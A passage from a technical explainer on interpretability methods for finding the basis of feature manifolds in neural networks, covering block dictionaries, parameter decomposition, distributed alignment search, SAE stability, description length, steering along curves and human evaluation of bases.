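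Huang and Hahn tested this division on GPT-2 Small against circuits identified in earlier research. They changed one piece of information, such as the previous word, and measured whether the effect on the output came mostly from one subspace. On a scale where 0 means an even spread and values near 1 mean strong concentration, their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the next best method. Two of the five tests gave the opposite result before they adjusted for the size or variance of the subspaces. These results are direct evidence that a language model represents some variables in separate multidimensional subspaces, but they don't show that the variables' values form curves.

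Requiring the subspaces to be perpendicular also limits how many variables the method can find. Their dimensions must add up to the dimension of the activation, so GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activations can contain at most 384 such planes. Block-sparse dictionaries avoid this limit by letting subspaces overlap and relying on only a few being active at once.

### What a block leaves undetermined

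After finding the right block, a researcher still has to choose axes inside it. Fel and colleagues use the length of $z_g$ to measure how strongly the concept is present, and run PCA on the block's contributions to describe position. As with the paired waves, PCA can't choose between axes of equal variance. For the curve block, they could use Fourier harmonics because they knew the orientation of each artificial curve.

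Length and position are also hard to separate unless every point on the manifold is equally far from the origin. On a straight scale centred on zero, length measures distance from the middle, and the middle value looks the same as the concept's absence. In the lighting block, for example, length followed the amount of light, so a researcher who reads length as presence would conclude that the concept is nearly absent when an object is dimly lit.

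Most of these methods also require the researcher to set one block size in advance. If the size is too large, unrelated concepts can share a block. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three linear features in a single three-dimensional block. They tried a mixture of blocks with one, two and three directions, but training did not match them to manifolds of the right size. The larger blocks were selected too often. This is expected, because an activation's projection onto a random three-dimensional subspace is about 1.7 times as long as its projection onto a single random direction. Correcting for this caused the smallest blocks to be selected too often. Matching manifolds to blocks of the right size would have lowered the loss, but once a block represented a manifold, training could not move the manifold to another block without temporarily making the reconstruction worse.

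Even a block of the right size describes a flat space, not the curve inside it. A two-dimensional block for the days of the week would fit a continuous ring and seven separate points equally well. It would also include every point in between, including the centre, where the model may have no activations. Researchers who want to steer along the curve therefore have to fit it separately, as Fel and colleagues did with their grid.

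## Taking the directions from the network's own computation

Principal components, sparse dictionaries and blocks all choose directions by how well they describe the activations. The fourth option chooses them by what the network does with the activations, which requires looking at the weights or intervening on the model. This can answer some questions that can't be answered from the activations alone, such as whether a network treats the months as one circle or as twelve separate items. The methods work well on toy models, but evidence from language models is still limited.

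### Animals and attributes

Suppose two networks place the months on the same circle. In the first network, the next layer has one neuron, which distinguishes summer from winter. In the second, the next layer has twelve neurons, each of which responds to one month. The first network needs one direction and the second needs twelve, but their activations on the circle are identical, so a method that uses only those activations cannot distinguish the two networks.

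A single network can also use two descriptions at once. Imagine a language model with a thousand animal features, each with its own direction $f_i$, in a subspace of only fifty dimensions. The same subspace is spanned by fifty attribute directions $g_j$, such as size, furriness and length of tail. Every animal is then a sum of attributes, and we can write the activation in two ways:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} a_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} b_j g_j.$$

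Some circuits read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attributes, for instance to infer that a furry animal may trigger allergies. Circuits that deal with houses or economies may also use the size direction.

A sparsity penalty favours a dictionary of animals, because one animal coefficient replaces fifty attribute coefficients. But a circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections in that dictionary, while a circuit that looks up elephants has fifty connections in a dictionary of attributes. Combining all 1,050 directions in one dictionary doesn't help, because the animal terms and the attribute terms each sum to the activation $x$, so together they give $2x$. We could halve every coefficient, but then the elephant circuit would seem to get half of its input from the elephant feature and half from the attributes. All the directions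 are correct, but no dictionary's coefficients can match all the values that the circuits read. We can only tell that the network uses both descriptions by looking at its circuits.

One objection is that the attributes are the real units, since this model has no "elephant" apart from grey, big and so on. The model couldn't represent an elephant with arbitrary attributes, but it could represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction. Two random directions in fifty dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, so a circuit could still recognise the elephant. As with any features in superposition, only a few attributes can be added before the interference becomes too large.

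Further training raises another objection. If the model learns how many points each animal's name scores in Scrabble, new circuits may read "grey, big and high-scoring" while old ones still read "grey and big". Calling both directions "elephant" would then be misleading, which is a good reason to report them separately. But the same change could happen in a model whose animals have no shared attributes.

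The example shows that features need not form a dictionary for the activations, even if every feature is one-dimensional and linearly readable. It is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often real models mix descriptions.

### Axes that the architecture singles out

The easiest directions to get from the computation are those in a privileged basis, such as the neuron axes of a layer with a ReLU. A ReLU maps $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the vector by 45°, we get $(1.41, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The result depends on which axes the ReLU acts along, so the neuron axes matter to the computation whether or not a human can label them.

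The residual stream has no such axes by design, because layers read from it and add to it through weight matrices. As with the word embeddings earlier, we can rotate the stream and adjust those matrices to compensate, without changing the network's output. Some normalisation steps scale each coordinate separately, but we can fold that scaling into the weights that follow.

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether activations line up with privileged axes. Bird trained small image autoencoders whose activation functions act along directions other than the neuron axes. One model had 24 neurons and 48 such directions. Bird then rotated a cone through each plane spanned by two of the directions and counted the activations within about 26° of the cone's centre line.

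The count rose and fell in step with the chosen directions in trained networks but not in untrained ones. The activations did not line up with the neuron axes when the activation function singled out other directions. No activation function came directly before the layer Bird examined, so the learned weights must have produced the alignment.

This is good evidence that the choice of activation function can cause alignment, at least in small autoencoders. Bird excluded other possible causes, such as normalisation and some kinds of optimiser, which may also single out axes in larger models. A residual stream designed without special axes may therefore still have them after training. Bird also notes that activations can cluster around an axis that doesn't represent a single human concept.

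Nonlinearities also limit the range over which a direction has a consistent effect. In a post on the "polytope lens", Black, Sharkey and colleagues describe how ReLU neurons divide activation space into many flat-sided regions. Within each region, the later layers together multiply the activation by a single matrix and add a constant. Scaling an activation can move it into another region, where the later layers respond differently. For example, scaling up an image model's activations for a cougar made it predict "cheetah".

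Black and colleagues found many directions in GPT2-small with largely consistent meanings, so directions can be useful despite the regions. But a manifold can pass through several regions, and the directions that affect later layers may change from one region to the next.

### Doing without coordinates

A more radical view is that interpretability tools shouldn't depend on coordinates at all. The next layer could undo any smooth, reversible transformation of the activations, even a nonlinear one, just as it could undo a rotation. If a result changes under such a transformation, it may reflect our choice of coordinates rather than the network.

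The Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's activations with respect to the current ones, describes the step between the layers near any one activation. Only its rank is independent of coordinates. New coordinates turn $J$ into $BJA^{-1}$, where $A$ and $B$ are invertible matrices, and by choosing $A$ and $B$ we can turn $J$ into any other matrix of the same size and rank. A low rank is still informative. If a 512-dimensional layer affects the next one only through a 22-dimensional summary, $J$ has rank at most 22 in every coordinate system.

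Beyond a single point, a change of coordinates also preserves topology, such as whether the activations that lead to the same output form a line, a loop or several separate pieces. For a feature manifold, it preserves the intrinsic dimension and the difference between a loop and an open curve, but not curvature, cosines or ringing. A suitable transformation can straighten the helix of years into a line, so even its embedding dimension depends on the coordinates.

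If we allow any change of coordinates, we can make the connections between any two layers sparse, so finding sparse connections would be uninformative. For most purposes, we therefore have to restrict which coordinates are allowed. The restriction could be based on, for example, the structure of the data, the activation functions or the way training starts. One proposal is to reject coordinates that would change completely after a small change in the weights. The methods below mostly use linear changes of coordinates and choose among them based on the network's computation.

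### The local interaction basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, choose directions by how much they affect the next layer. They work backwards from the last layer and treat each earlier layer in two steps:

1. Centre the activations, run PCA, drop directions with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. Compute the Jacobian $J(x)$ from these coordinates to the next layer's features for every data point. Rotate to the eigenvectors of
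$$M = \sum_x J(x)^\top J(x),$$
drop those with eigenvalues near zero, and scale the others by their importance.

A small change along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue has a large effect on the next layer over the whole dataset. The first step removes directions that the activations don't use, and the second removes those that the next layer doesn't use.

In one of the two networks at the start of this section, a single neuron separates summer from winter, so every nonzero Jacobian points along the summer direction. The method keeps that direction and drops the other, although the variance PCA measures is the same along both. In the other network, twelve neurons each respond to one month. Their directions are spread evenly around the circle, so $M$ is a multiple of the identity and all axes in the plane are equally good. The method also can't return all twelve directions, because it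 never returns more directions than there are dimensions.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their basis with PCA on a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Across five trained copies, they found about 14 irrelevant directions in the middle layer with PCA and 3 with their method. But their directions were no more likely than principal components to represent a single frequency.

The method did better on a small image classifier. At each layer, it found one direction that distinguished animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several components. Whether an image showed an animal or a vehicle explained only 54% of the variance along this direction, so the direction could have had a second function. To test this, the researchers replaced each image's value along the direction with the average for its true category, animal or vehicle. Accuracy over all ten classes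 rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which suggests that much of the remaining variance was noise.

On GPT2-small, the researchers could interpret the first four directions, which track a token's position in the text. Two of them vary like waves and account for a helix that others had already noticed. Most of the other directions they examined had no clear meaning, and PCA's directions were about as interpretable overall. In either basis, they could remove 80–95% of the interactions between layers while raising the model's loss by less than 0.1, so their basis had little advantage over PCA in this respect too. They suspect the method failed because language models use more features than dimensions.

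### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition allows more directions than dimensions because it splits the weights instead of the activations. In its simplest form, it writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Each piece reads the activation along $V_c$ and writes the result along $U_c$. Although the pieces must sum to the weights, the activation need not be a sum of the read directions.

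This avoids the double counting in the animal example. Suppose a layer has twelve neurons for the months and a thirteenth for summer, all reading from the same plane. If we give each neuron its own piece of $W$, the thirteen pieces add up exactly to $W$ because each writes to a different neuron. Two pieces would be enough to rebuild $W$, but every month would need both. With thirteen pieces, a winter month needs only its own piece, and a summer month needs its own piece and the summer piece.

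Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It looks for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, keeps the top few and trains them to reproduce the network's output. Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons. But each component is as large as the whole network, so the method takes a lot of compute.

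*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses rank-one pieces and tests them by removing random amounts of those that seem unnecessary. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends this approach to transformers, including GPT2-small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter test and decomposes a complete but small language model with 67 million parameters.

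In this latest version, a second network gives each piece a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every token. The method then multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1.$$

A piece with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 may be on, off or anywhere in between. The output should stay nearly the same for every allowed combination. Training checks random combinations and searches for the ones that change the output most.

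This requirement rules out some tilings. If a layer copies a circle of months, a decomposition could use twelve pieces, each of which copies one month correctly, and mark only the current month's piece as important. This works when the other eleven are off, but they must also be harmless when they are on, and all twelve together make every vector six times too long. The decomposition therefore has to use two perpendicular pieces that cover the plane. In the layer with twelve month neurons, separate pieces are harmless because each neuron's threshold keeps it off for other months. In principle, then, we can use this method to find out whether the network divides the circle or a dictionary has imposed the division.

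Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar argument for why their method shouldn't split a two-dimensional mechanism into many pieces. To test for splitting, they varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, and the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. They also trained transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that approximate a layer's output from its input, and found that the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size.

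The main decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. Many were easy to describe. In the second attention layer, one piece of the query matrix responds to forms of "to be" and one piece of the key matrix responds to "it". Together they help detect phrases such as "it is". Query and key matrices determine which tokens attend to which, and in the character-counting case they also rotate a manifold. Most pieces of these matrices spread over several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have split them up.

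The decomposition is still far from exact. Using only the pieces marked as important, the model performed about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. Running the search for harmful combinations for longer also showed that supposedly unimportant pieces can change the output drastically. The KL divergence from the original output, a measure of how much the predicted probabilities change, rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness but don't think it should be complete, because a strong enough search can exploit faint interference between circuits that are normally inactive.

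Editing the pieces gives some independent evidence that they are useful. The researchers changed the write direction of one piece that was active at the start of emoticons, so that the model predicted a surprised face. Conventional fine-tuning with 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects than the edit, and the researchers say they chose a favourable case. A separate post, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, reports that fine-tuning a single scaling factor destroyed a model's ability to predict German text.

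For a feature manifold, the important results would be the read directions of the pieces that use it. Bushnaq and colleagues' case studies cover attention, pronouns, brackets and emoticons, so they don't show whether the method would give one plane or seven pieces for a language model's days of the week.

### Distributed alignment search

Unlike parameter decomposition, distributed alignment search needs a hypothesis about the computation. The researcher writes down a causal model, a small algorithm with named variables, and looks for the part of the activation that plays the role of one variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method.

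Suppose the task is "three months from January" and the causal model has a variable for the starting month. We run the network on this base prompt and on a source prompt that starts with August. We then rotate both activations, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, and rotate back:

$$h' = R^\top\big(P R\,h_{\text{source}} + (I-P)R\,h_{\text{base}}\big).$$

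Here $R$ is the rotation and $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates. According to the causal model, the answer should change from April to November. Training adjusts $R$ by gradient descent until the network gives the predicted answers for many pairs of prompts.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how often the network and the causal model give the same output after such a swap. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, a perfect score for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in both. The original method requires the researcher to try different values of $k$. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, replaces this search with a learned mask that determines $k$.

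Like a block, the method identifies a subspace but not the axes inside it. It also inserts only values that the network produced on real prompts, so a perfect score for the plane of the months would show that the plane carries the month, but not whether points between the months mean anything.

A perfect score also doesn't show that the chosen variable is a basic unit. The 2023 paper found perfect alignments for two relations, whether two objects are equal and whether one word entails another. The subspace for entailment could be divided further into parts that represented the identities of the words, so the network may have stored the words, from which the relation can be computed. The subspace for equality could not be divided this way, so there is a stronger case that equality is a basic unit.

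### Two ways a swap can mislead

Makelov and colleagues (2023) objected that a subspace swap can succeed through a dormant pathway, one that the network doesn't normally use for the task. In a two-dimensional example, suppose the first coordinate is 1 for summer and −1 for winter, but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate can strongly affect the output, but it is always 0 on the task's prompts, so the network must get the season from somewhere else.

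With winter at $(-1, 0)$ as the base and summer at $(1, 0)$ as the source, swapping either coordinate alone does not change the output. But swapping along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ moves the base activation to $(0, 1)$, which activates the second coordinate and can change the output to "summer". Gradient descent may find this direction because it produces the desired answer, although the network never uses it to represent the season. The search for harmful combinations in parameter decomposition can exploit inactive circuits in a similar way.

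In a response, Wu and colleagues argued that explanations researchers would accept can also fit the description of an illusion. For example, if summer is at $(1, 1)$, winter is at $(-1, -1)$ and later layers use only the second coordinate, the diagonal correctly describes how the network stores the season, even though later layers ignore part of it. This differs from an illusion because the part that affects the output also varies with the season on ordinary prompts. Researchers can check this by recording that part before any swap, and by swapping it alone.

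The other problem arises when a more flexible map replaces the rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method in this more general form, with any learnable, invertible function in place of $R$. This might suit manifolds, since a curved map could turn a circle into an angle, but Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that unrestricted nonlinear maps can match almost any algorithm to a network.

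Suppose a model in the calendar task answers every prompt of the form "$k$ months from $X$" correctly and has a different activation for each prompt. An unrestricted map can act as a lookup table that turns each activation into the pair $(X, k)$. Swapping $X$ and mapping back then gives the activation of another real prompt, which the model already answers correctly, so the map gets a perfect score regardless of what the model does with the months.

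We could also build a table for the algorithm that Feucht and colleagues reported, which computes an ordinary sum as an intermediate step. If a swap produced a combination that no prompt has, the table could return an unused activation that leads to the right answer. Both algorithms would get a perfect score, so we couldn't tell from the score which one the model uses.

Restricting the map to rotations makes success more informative, but it assumes that each variable has its own flat subspace. Even a rotation has many free parameters and can overfit a small set of prompts, so researchers should test it on months or combinations left out of training. For a curved feature, a reasonable compromise is a map with too few free parameters to store a table of answers, such as the angle on a fitted circle.

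## Testing a basis: stability, description length, steering and human judgement

A researcher can test a chosen basis in four ways. The first is to retrain with a new random seed and check that the same parts reappear, because labels and edits mean little if they don't. Description length comes next because measuring it requires only the activations. Steering and human judgement come last because steering requires running the model on altered activations and human judgement requires recruiting people. A basis can pass one test and fail another. PCA, for example, returns nearly the same directions every time but can show waves that the network doesn't use.

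### Stability

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then matched the atoms of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted an atom as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the atoms were shared, and only 30% were shared for SAEs with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B.

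Even with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's atoms had no match in any of the others. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active atoms, and rose with longer training. Very small dictionaries can be stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a match of 93.3% across five seeds for an SAE with 15 atoms.

Bhalla and colleagues think manifolds may explain the instability. Many bases or tilings describe the same curve equally well, so training with different seeds may produce different ones. Paulo and Belrose had also suggested that different seeds might lead to different ways of "linearizing" nonlinear features.

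This explanation is more plausible for manifolds that span at least three dimensions, or for uneven tilings, than for even tilings of a flat circle. Suppose one SAE reconstructs a circle from four atoms at right angles, and another uses the same four atoms turned by 45°. Each atom still has a cosine of 0.71 with its nearest counterpart, just enough to count as a match. With more than four evenly spaced atoms, the nearest counterpart is closer still. Different even tilings of a flat circle therefore can't produce unmatched decoder directions at this threshold, although the encoder directions may still differ. In three dimensions, six atoms (one for each sign of each axis) can be turned so that each atom's best cosine with the original set is 0.67. In four dimensions, eight atoms can be turned so that it is 0.5.

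For a manifold, it makes more sense to compare subspaces than atoms. If the relevant atoms span $k$ dimensions in each of two runs, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ project onto the two spans, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{tr}(P_1P_2).$$

This is 1 for identical subspaces and about $k/d$ for random ones in a $d$-dimensional space. It is exactly 1 for the two four-atom codes.

Bhalla and colleagues' explanation has so far been tested only indirectly. They compared SAEs with different architectures on Llama-3.1-8B and found that decoder directions and activity on random text aligned weakly, while activity on inputs from a single manifold aligned strongly. This fits the explanation, but any SAE that reconstructs a curve well has to preserve its shape, so some alignment was almost guaranteed. The comparison also didn't vary the random seed.

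In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) varied the seed across 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 atoms, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52% of an SAE's atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable atoms rarely had individual counterparts in other runs, but together they spanned a similar subspace in every run.

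That subspace is much larger than the plane of a circle, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The unstable atoms also tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, which are unlikely to reflect a continuous concept. Removing the unstable atoms hardly affected reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as they did stable atoms.

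Gerasimov and colleagues also made artificial data from 80 features in generic directions and 20 features that shared a plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Crowding features into a small subspace can therefore make them unstable, although these 20 were separate directions, not a continuous curve. The researchers say this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

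One of their results is hard to explain by tiling alone. On GPT-2, an SAE with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the coefficients had only 0.3% unstable atoms, compared with 9.8% for a TopK SAE with about as many active atoms. The ReLU SAE also explained less of the variance, 83% instead of 89%. But rotating a tiling around an evenly covered circle doesn't change the loss for either kind of SAE, so something else must account for much of the difference in stability.

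A direct test would be to retrain an SAE many times and track its atoms on one known manifold, such as the years. If the explanation is right, the tiles should move from run to run while the subspace and the reconstructed curve stay the same. None of these studies does this. Gurnee and colleagues found character-count features that hardly changed with dictionary size, which suggests that some tilings are less arbitrary than the explanation implies.

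Instability may also be less general than the 30% figure suggests. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of up to 131,072 atoms on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in an SAE with roughly 4,000 atoms had matches in all five larger SAEs. Peng and colleagues argue that larger dictionaries keep the most common features and add rarer ones. SAEs trained on different collections of text still shared 26–59% of their features, depending on the pair. These experiments varied size and data, so they don't contradict the seed results, but they are evidence that not all dictionary features are accidents of training.

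A basis that survives retraining depends on the data and the method, not on the seed. Stability is also a useful check on labels. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable atoms disappeared, but the atoms could still score highly on automatic explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction loss. For a manifold, reports should also include the overlap of the subspaces.

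### Description length

In its notes of May 2023, Anthropic proposed defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". A table of activations can be factored as $A = SD$, where $S$ holds the sparse codes and $D$ the dictionary's atoms. Simplicity can be measured by the total number of bits needed to store $S$ and $D$. A larger dictionary takes more bits to store but can reduce the bits needed for $S$, so an intermediate dictionary size may minimize the total.

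The team tried this on artificial data, made by randomly projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. They varied the dictionary size and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and plotted reconstruction error against total information. Dictionaries with the true number of features gave the best trade-off. The notes suggest that a similar optimum in real activations would be significant evidence that the activations contain real features.

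Peng and colleagues prove that if a dictionary describes every activation exactly with at most $K$ features, and the data are varied enough, no other exact dictionary needs fewer features per input. They also prove that any smaller exact dictionary needs at least $2K$ features for some input. But the proof assumes that coefficients are non-negative and that no combination of up to $2K$ features cancels out. A circle centred on the origin breaks the second assumption, because adding the codes of two opposite points gives a combination of at most $2K$ features that equals zero. The theorem therefore gives little guidance on how to describe such a manifold.

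We can compute the cost for a simple case. Suppose a dictionary has $N$ directions in blocks of $b$, with $k$ blocks active and $q$ bits for each coefficient. The code for one activation then takes

$$L = k\Big(\log_2\frac{N}{b} + bq\Big)$$

bits. The logarithm is the cost of naming a block, and $bq$ is the cost of the position inside it. With 16,384 single atoms and 8 bits per coefficient, each active atom costs 14 + 8 = 22 bits. A block of two out of 8,192 costs 13 + 16 = 29 bits. The table assumes that the atoms or blocks fit the manifold's subspace exactly.

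| Dictionary | Single direction | Circle (two dimensions) | Manifold spanning four dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 single atoms | 22 | 44 | 88 |
| 8,192 blocks of two | 29 | 29 | 58 |
| 4,096 blocks of four | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| 2,048 blocks of eight | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The description is shortest when the block size matches the manifold's embedding dimension. If blocks are too small, the description has to identify several of them, and if they are too large, it uses extra bits on coordinates that are always zero. The best block size for a whole network depends on its mixture of concepts. If every active concept is either a single direction or a circle, single atoms give a shorter description than blocks of two only when more than about 68% of the active concepts are single directions.

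Which description is shorter also depends on the precision of the coefficients. For a circle, two single atoms and one block of four both take 44 bits at 8 bits per coefficient. At 4 bits per coefficient, the atoms take 36 bits and the block 28, while at 12 the atoms take 52 and the block 60. A comparison is therefore meaningful only at a stated accuracy. Fel and colleagues fixed the accuracy when they measured description lengths on DINOv3, and found small differences between block sizes.

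Encoding one active atom takes 22 bits, fewer than a block of two, but tiling a circle this way needs many more atoms to reach the same accuracy. Rounding a block's two coordinates, each between −1 and 1, to 8 bits each gives a squared error of at most about 0.00003 on a unit circle. Matching that with one active atom at a time takes about 570 evenly spaced atoms. A dictionary of 16,384 atoms therefore has room for 28 tiled circles, compared with 8,192 circles if the atoms are grouped into blocks of two.

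Storing the atoms also takes bits. At 8 bits per entry, 16,384 directions in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions need about 537 million bits. This adds about one bit per activation over the 500 million tokens on which Bhalla and colleagues trained their SAEs, but 537 bits per activation over a sample of one million. All four dictionaries in the table have the same number of directions, so storage doesn't change their order, but it does matter when a tiling adds atoms. If we replace a circle's two directions with 64 tiles, the extra directions take about two million bits. Saving 7 bits each time the concept appears offsets this only after about 290,000 appearances, and the tiled description is still less accurate.

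These figures depend on how we store the dictionary. Anthropic's experiment fitted one histogram to all the entries of $D$, without using the fact that 64 atoms lie in one plane. Storing the plane once and an angle for each atom would make the code far shorter. We could also replace a block's two coordinates with an angle and an intensity without using more bits, or drop the intensity and save 8 bits if it never varies. But then we would also have to store the map from angles to activations.

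A short description shows that a basis fits the regularities in the activations, but not which parts the network reads. In the example with a thousand animals and fifty attributes, description length favours the animals, just as a sparsity penalty does, even though some circuits read only the attributes.

### Steering

On a circle of radius one, the midpoint of a straight move between two points separated by an angle $\Delta$ lies at distance $\cos(\Delta/2)$ from the centre. For opposite points this distance is zero, so nothing is left of the concept halfway. It is 0.71 for points 90° apart, 0.90 for neighbouring weekdays and 0.97 for neighbouring months, so short moves stay close to the circle.

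Steering with a single atom causes a different problem by moving the activation off the circle. If we start at 0° and keep adding the atom at 90°, the direction approaches 90° but never reaches it. To get to 80°, we have to add 5.7 times the original vector's length, and the result is 5.8 times as long as the original. To move along the circle, we have to remove the old position while adding the new one. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that leaving the manifold in this way is why steering with individual SAE features is often ineffective or brittle.

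Their own method of moving in small steps between averages produced smooth changes for temperature, as it had for weekdays. With the prompt "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside, which is", the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly along a path through the averages of 5 to 10 temperature ranges. Because the path was a chain of short moves, this result doesn't show that one long straight move would have failed.

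Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, compared steering along a straight line with steering along a curve. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, so that its predictions for the next number reflected an estimated mean and spread. The activations for means from 300 to 700 lay on a curve. Moving in a straight line from one average activation to another changed the predicted mean but also pushed the predictions far from the normal distributions with the original standard deviation of 100. Moving along a smooth curve through the averages kept them much closer. This is a good test because it checks a property, the standard deviation, that the edit was not supposed to change.

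Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made a larger comparison on layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts asked for a weekday, month, letter or age, for instance the day that comes four days after Monday. The researchers took these steps:

1. Average the activations for each correct answer and fit a smooth curve through the averages, in 64 principal components.
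2. Average the model's output probabilities for each answer and fit a second curve through those.
3. Move between every pair of answers, either along the activation curve or in a straight line, with 50 points on each path and 16 prompts.
4. Measure how far the outputs stray from the curve of normal outputs.

The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ was $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$, which is zero if they are identical. The researchers call the sum of these distances along a path its energy. They also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the normal curve, and checked whether these traced the activation curve. The $R^2$ columns show how well the path they found and a straight line each match the activation curve.

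| Task | Energy along the curve | Energy of the straight path | $R^2$ of the path found from outputs | $R^2$ of the straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Straight paths had about 2.8 times as much energy on average. The ratios are safer to use than the absolute values, which may be on a different scale from the one the paper's formula implies. If the energy is an average distance, as in that formula, the value of 5.21 for ages would mean that the steered and normal outputs overlap by only about 0.5%, which doesn't fit the smooth transitions in the plots. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), which learns the activation manifold without labels, uses the same measure and fits the output curve in the same way.

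Steering along the curve moved probability from each value to the next. Steering along a straight line often made it jump between distant values, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". A flat circle wouldn't produce most of these jumps. For two values 144° apart on a circle, the midpoint of the line between them has an inner product of 0.31 with the value halfway around the arc and 0.10 with each end, so the halfway value should still get the most probability. On the five-dimensional curve from the section on Fourier modes, the inner product is 0 with the halfway value and 0.5 with each end, so the ends should get more. The jumps therefore suggest that the curve bends through more than two dimensions.

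But they don't show that the values in between mean anything. If each weekday had its own perpendicular direction, a straight path would also jump from start to end, and a curve through the days in calendar order would still visit them in that order, because the researcher chose it. A curve through the same averages in scrambled order would be a useful control. The layer also matters. Gupta and colleagues saw smooth changes at layer 28 of the same model but not at layer 2. The search from outputs back to activations is stronger evidence because it doesn't start from the fitted curve, although its match for ages is only moderate.

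Wurgaft and colleagues also gave the model random walks on a 5 × 5 grid whose squares were labelled with arbitrary words, and the activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted position along one axis of the grid and barely changed it along the other. This is closer to a test of a basis, because it checks whether each coordinate has its own effect.

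Straight steering is often good enough. In Wurgaft and colleagues' comparison, straight and curved paths start and end at the same averages, so a researcher who only wants to turn Monday into Thursday gets the same result from either. Straight steering also suits concepts with two values, which have no intermediate values to skip. Park and colleagues' male-to-female vector, for example, worked as a straight direction. Short moves also stay near the curve. *Why Steering Works* (2026) includes this in its model, where a straight move degrades the output more slowly when it runs parallel to the nearby part of the manifold. The curved path is more useful when the intermediate values matter or the strength of the edit is uncertain.

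Successful steering along a curve supports the curve but not any particular basis for it, because moving from Monday to Tuesday gives the same activation whether we compute it with an angle, Fourier modes or seven tiles. To test the basis, we need to edit one part of it at a time, as with the frequencies in GPT-2-XL.

### Human judgement

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, asked people to compare two bases directly, an image classifier's own neurons and a set of directions from dictionary learning. They ran three online experiments with 481 participants in total, using the classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16. They measured visual coherence, meaning whether people could recognise a common pattern in the images that activate a unit most and pick out the same pattern in new images.

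Dictionary directions were consistently more coherent than neurons, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. Only the dictionary directions showed that ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16. The researchers attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50, which makes it harder to tell what the network represents from single neurons.

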